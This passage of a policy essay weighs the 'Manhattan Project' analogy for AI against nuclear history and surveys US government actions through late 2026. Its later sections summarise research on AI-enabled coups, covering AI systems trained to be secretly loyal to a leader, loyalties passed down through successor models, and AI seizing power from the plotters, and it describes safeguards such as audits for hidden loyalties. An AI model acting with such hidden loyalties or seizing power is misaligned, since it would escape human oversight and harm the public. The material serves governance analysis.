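That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level abilities across most mental tasks (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

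The wartime record only partly supports Aschenbrenner. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most after the war. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ord concludes from this that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so a country that put off safety research until the last moment would have little time for it. State control also did not guarantee control by elected politicians. Truman learned what the programme was for only after he became president, and Groves wrote the order for the atomic strikes.

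Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style alternative would avoid some of this. But a government would find it much harder to separate open from secret work in AI than in space, because the same model may be able to both design a drug and break into a computer network.

The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that talent and steady research funding mattered most to the Manhattan Project, and that China has understood this better than the United States. It is right about talent, since good physicists were very hard to replace, but most of the money went on factories rather than research. An opinion piece in Common Dreams opposes a second Manhattan Project because wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Secrecy did keep most of them out of the discussion, but the four physicists whom officials consulted recommended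 using the bomb, so a wider debate might not have changed the decision.

### Objections to state control and to the comparison

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as government shareholdings or profit-sharing. Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work. He argues that if the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

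The precedents give some support to the view that state control holds back private industry. The atomic monopoly of 1946 delayed a private nuclear industry, and export controls held back American encryption companies. But a state programme can pursue several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when Groves funded several ways of making bomb material. Government control of AI would not be a rare kind of event either, since by one rough estimate 28 per cent of major American innovations since 1886 have involved such control.

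Gibbons is more concerned with where the nuclear comparison misleads. She accepts that it is useful as a warning against leaving huge decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear strike or a chief executive who can release a dangerous model. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people use it for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. She also quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve. A company that lets anyone download a model gives up most of its control over how it is used in a single decision, whereas a president who keeps the bombs can decide each time whether to use one.

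Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early development of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. She lists several differences between the two technologies. AI is software, it is advancing unusually fast, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology almost from the start. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and have had no shared shock like Hiroshima.

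Hatz thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is still useful, because most of its uses do not require the two to be alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that writers can adapt. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The United States took such a proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946. According to one work she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals would probably see an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead in the same way.

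Her defence is reasonable for researchers, who can notice when a precedent does not fit, but it is less reassuring for policy. She left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, so her review is better evidence of what careful scholars get from the comparison than of how often it misleads everyone else.

### What the US government had done by December 2026

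President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget. The department descends from the Manhattan Project and runs several of its former laboratories, but the new programme uses AI to speed up science rather than trying to build AGI. It aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

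After a year, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, working on 33 official "challenges", according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project applies AI to designing, licensing and operating nuclear plants, and another simulates the electricity grid. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. The total was $2.5 billion by late November.

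Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft included about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress had not passed a final budget when the programme's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, "We are limited by funding." Gil has also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to the programme, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

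In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took a share of GDP that would be worth more than $100 billion today. The Senate's figure for Genesis is less than 0.5% of that. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis in total, which is still small by comparison. So far, the programme has drawn on the Manhattan Project's reputation for urgency, but it has to ask Congress for money in public, as NASA did.

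The government has also put pressure on AI companies directly. The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in February 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had raised the Act as a threat in an ultimatum to Anthropic, during a dispute over the limits the company placed on military use of its AI. Trump invoked the Act that June, but for munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

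The Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. Anthropic said this was retaliation for opposing the use of its AI in lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California agreed in August, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation". A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the majority thought the restrictions built into Anthropic's Claude models, and the unresolved contract dispute, could make the company unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing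 such restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. The California ruling remained in force.

Reviews of new models are harder to classify. An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to give security agencies early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that this was voluntary and gave officials no power to block a release. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that in the same month Trump told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to help protect the companies' models and data centres from foreign adversaries. By August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that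 lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company that wants federal contracts may find a voluntary review hard to refuse. If Conner is right, officials have gained considerable influence over releases without a law that Congress could debate or a court could easily examine.

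Nationalisation has remained mostly talk. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that on 5 June Trump spoke favourably of making the public partners in them. Masnick (2026) cites reports that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 per cent stake. On 1 November, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described Trump as considering such stakes.

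State control of AI is more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US administration has bought shares. One is the chipmaker Intel, where a 9.9 per cent stake made the government the largest shareholder. A stake of 5 or 10 per cent might give the government influence and a share of the profits, but it would not let officials run the research as Leslie Groves did in the Manhattan Project.

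### Which sources of control carry over to AI

Governments controlled earlier programmes most easily when they owned scarce materials, provided the money, employed the scientists and wanted one clear product. Of these conditions, only the ownership of scarce materials applies well to AI.

Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Hatz discusses work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments can therefore control chips in a way they cannot control data or algorithms. But they also see limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Someone could also release or steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and unlike a bomb, weights can be copied indefinitely. Controlling chips is therefore a better way to limit who can build an advanced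 model than who can use one. In the United States, private companies also own most of the chips, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material.

State funding gives the government much less control over AI than it did over earlier programmes, because AI companies pay for their own research with money from investors and customers. In the Genesis Mission, the government even depends partly on the companies, which have promised more than five times what the Senate draft would provide. The government can still threaten to stop buying from them. The Anthropic case shows that this threat is serious, but also that a company with other customers can refuse and go to court.

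Most leading AI researchers work for these companies, too. Most people on the Manhattan Project also worked for contractors, but the Army was the only customer for DuPont's plutonium and told the company what to build. An AI company sells to millions of people and sets its own research goals. Losing a security clearance would also hurt an AI researcher less than it hurt Oppenheimer, since most of the field is not secret.

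The lack of one clear product may be the hardest problem for anyone who wants a new Manhattan Project for AI. The original project's goal was a working bomb, and Apollo's was to land an astronaut on the Moon. AI is a general-purpose technology, and people disagree about what would count as AGI, so officials could not easily tell whether a programme to build AGI was on schedule or had finished. A narrower goal, such as a system that defends military networks, would be easier to supervise.

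Congress could create some of the missing conditions by law, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, though that was much easier because the government already owned the industry.

### Could AI replace the people a coup needs?

In most of the earlier cases, anyone who wanted to seize power needed other people's help, and the revolts in Algiers and Moscow collapsed when too few soldiers supported them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors, argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint.

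"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power. First, a head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. For example, the military might train robots to follow both the law and the president without making clear which comes first, and the robots might then obey an illegal order. Second, the leader of an AI company might replace his staff with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design its successors in the same way, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. Third, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the armed forces' robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

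In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general rebels only if $p_T(p_R - b) > c$. Suppose a company's chief executive does well out of the existing order, so that $b = 0.6$, and would lose $c = 0.1$ by attempting a coup. With no foreign enemy, $p_T$ is 1, so he would need a chance of success, $p_R$, above 0.7. A laboratory director without troops has a chance close to zero. Davidson and colleagues in effect argue that AI could greatly raise that chance without his having to recruit anyone. It might also lower $c$, because he would have fewer accomplices who could betray him.

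History supports the premise that needing other people's cooperation restrains those who seek power, though not in every case. Pakistan's army has seized power several times because its soldiers cooperated, and the SS forced prisoners to build rockets. Needing cooperation is therefore an unreliable protection, but if AI removed that need, one of the main reasons scientists and managers so rarely gained political power would disappear.

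Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared, but many researchers they cite think such AI could arrive within five or ten years. The first two routes also require governments or armed forces to hand important work to AI. Davidson and colleagues expect some caution about this, but think competition with a rival country could lead to rushed decisions.

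Another objection is that nobody may be able to make AI reliably loyal to anyone. The authors answer that plotters might not realise this, so their coup could succeed at first and the AI might then seize power from them. The risk could deter plotters only if they understood it.

The hardest question is whether rivals would stay idle. Beria's colleagues could remove him because he had to attend meetings with them and they could find officers willing to act. An AI company's rivals might also have advanced AI, and the government would still have an army. The danger is much greater if one project is far ahead of the others, which is why the advice on centralisation matters.

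### Safeguards for a centralised project

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to make any such project "coup-proof". Aschenbrenner argues nearly the opposite. He wants the government's chain of command to restrain company executives, while Davidson and colleagues worry that the people at the top of that chain would have the best AI to themselves.

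To prevent this, they propose dividing access and supervision. Several independent groups should be able to use the most capable systems, and both the executive and the legislature should employ enough experts to oversee the work. Auditors should examine the models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model or using an unrestricted version. They also recommend that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough military systems to stage a coup.

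Some of these ideas resemble the American arrangements for nuclear weapons after 1946, and their safeguards could fail in similar ways. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to champion the programme it was supposed to oversee, and presidents ended civilian custody of the bombs without a new vote in Congress. A centralised AI project would probably need some overseers who do not depend on its success, and limits that no single official can quietly relax.

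The safeguards also conflict with ordinary secrecy. Strict compartmentalisation would help a plotter at the top of the project, while wider access would make an internal plot harder but a leak more likely. Neither extreme is necessary, since an auditor can inspect a model without taking a copy. But a government that feared a rival above all would be tempted to limit access to a few people, as Roosevelt did.

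Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argue that he could not remove all of them alone and might never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. One safeguard they count on is a company's terms of service for government contracts, enforced by technical means. The September ruling against Anthropic makes this safeguard look weaker. The restrictions in that case concerned weapons and surveillance, not coups, but the court accepted that a supplier's built-in limits could be a reason to exclude the supplier. Congress could avoid the problem by putting limits on military AI into law, so that they would not depend on what a contractor was willing to refuse.
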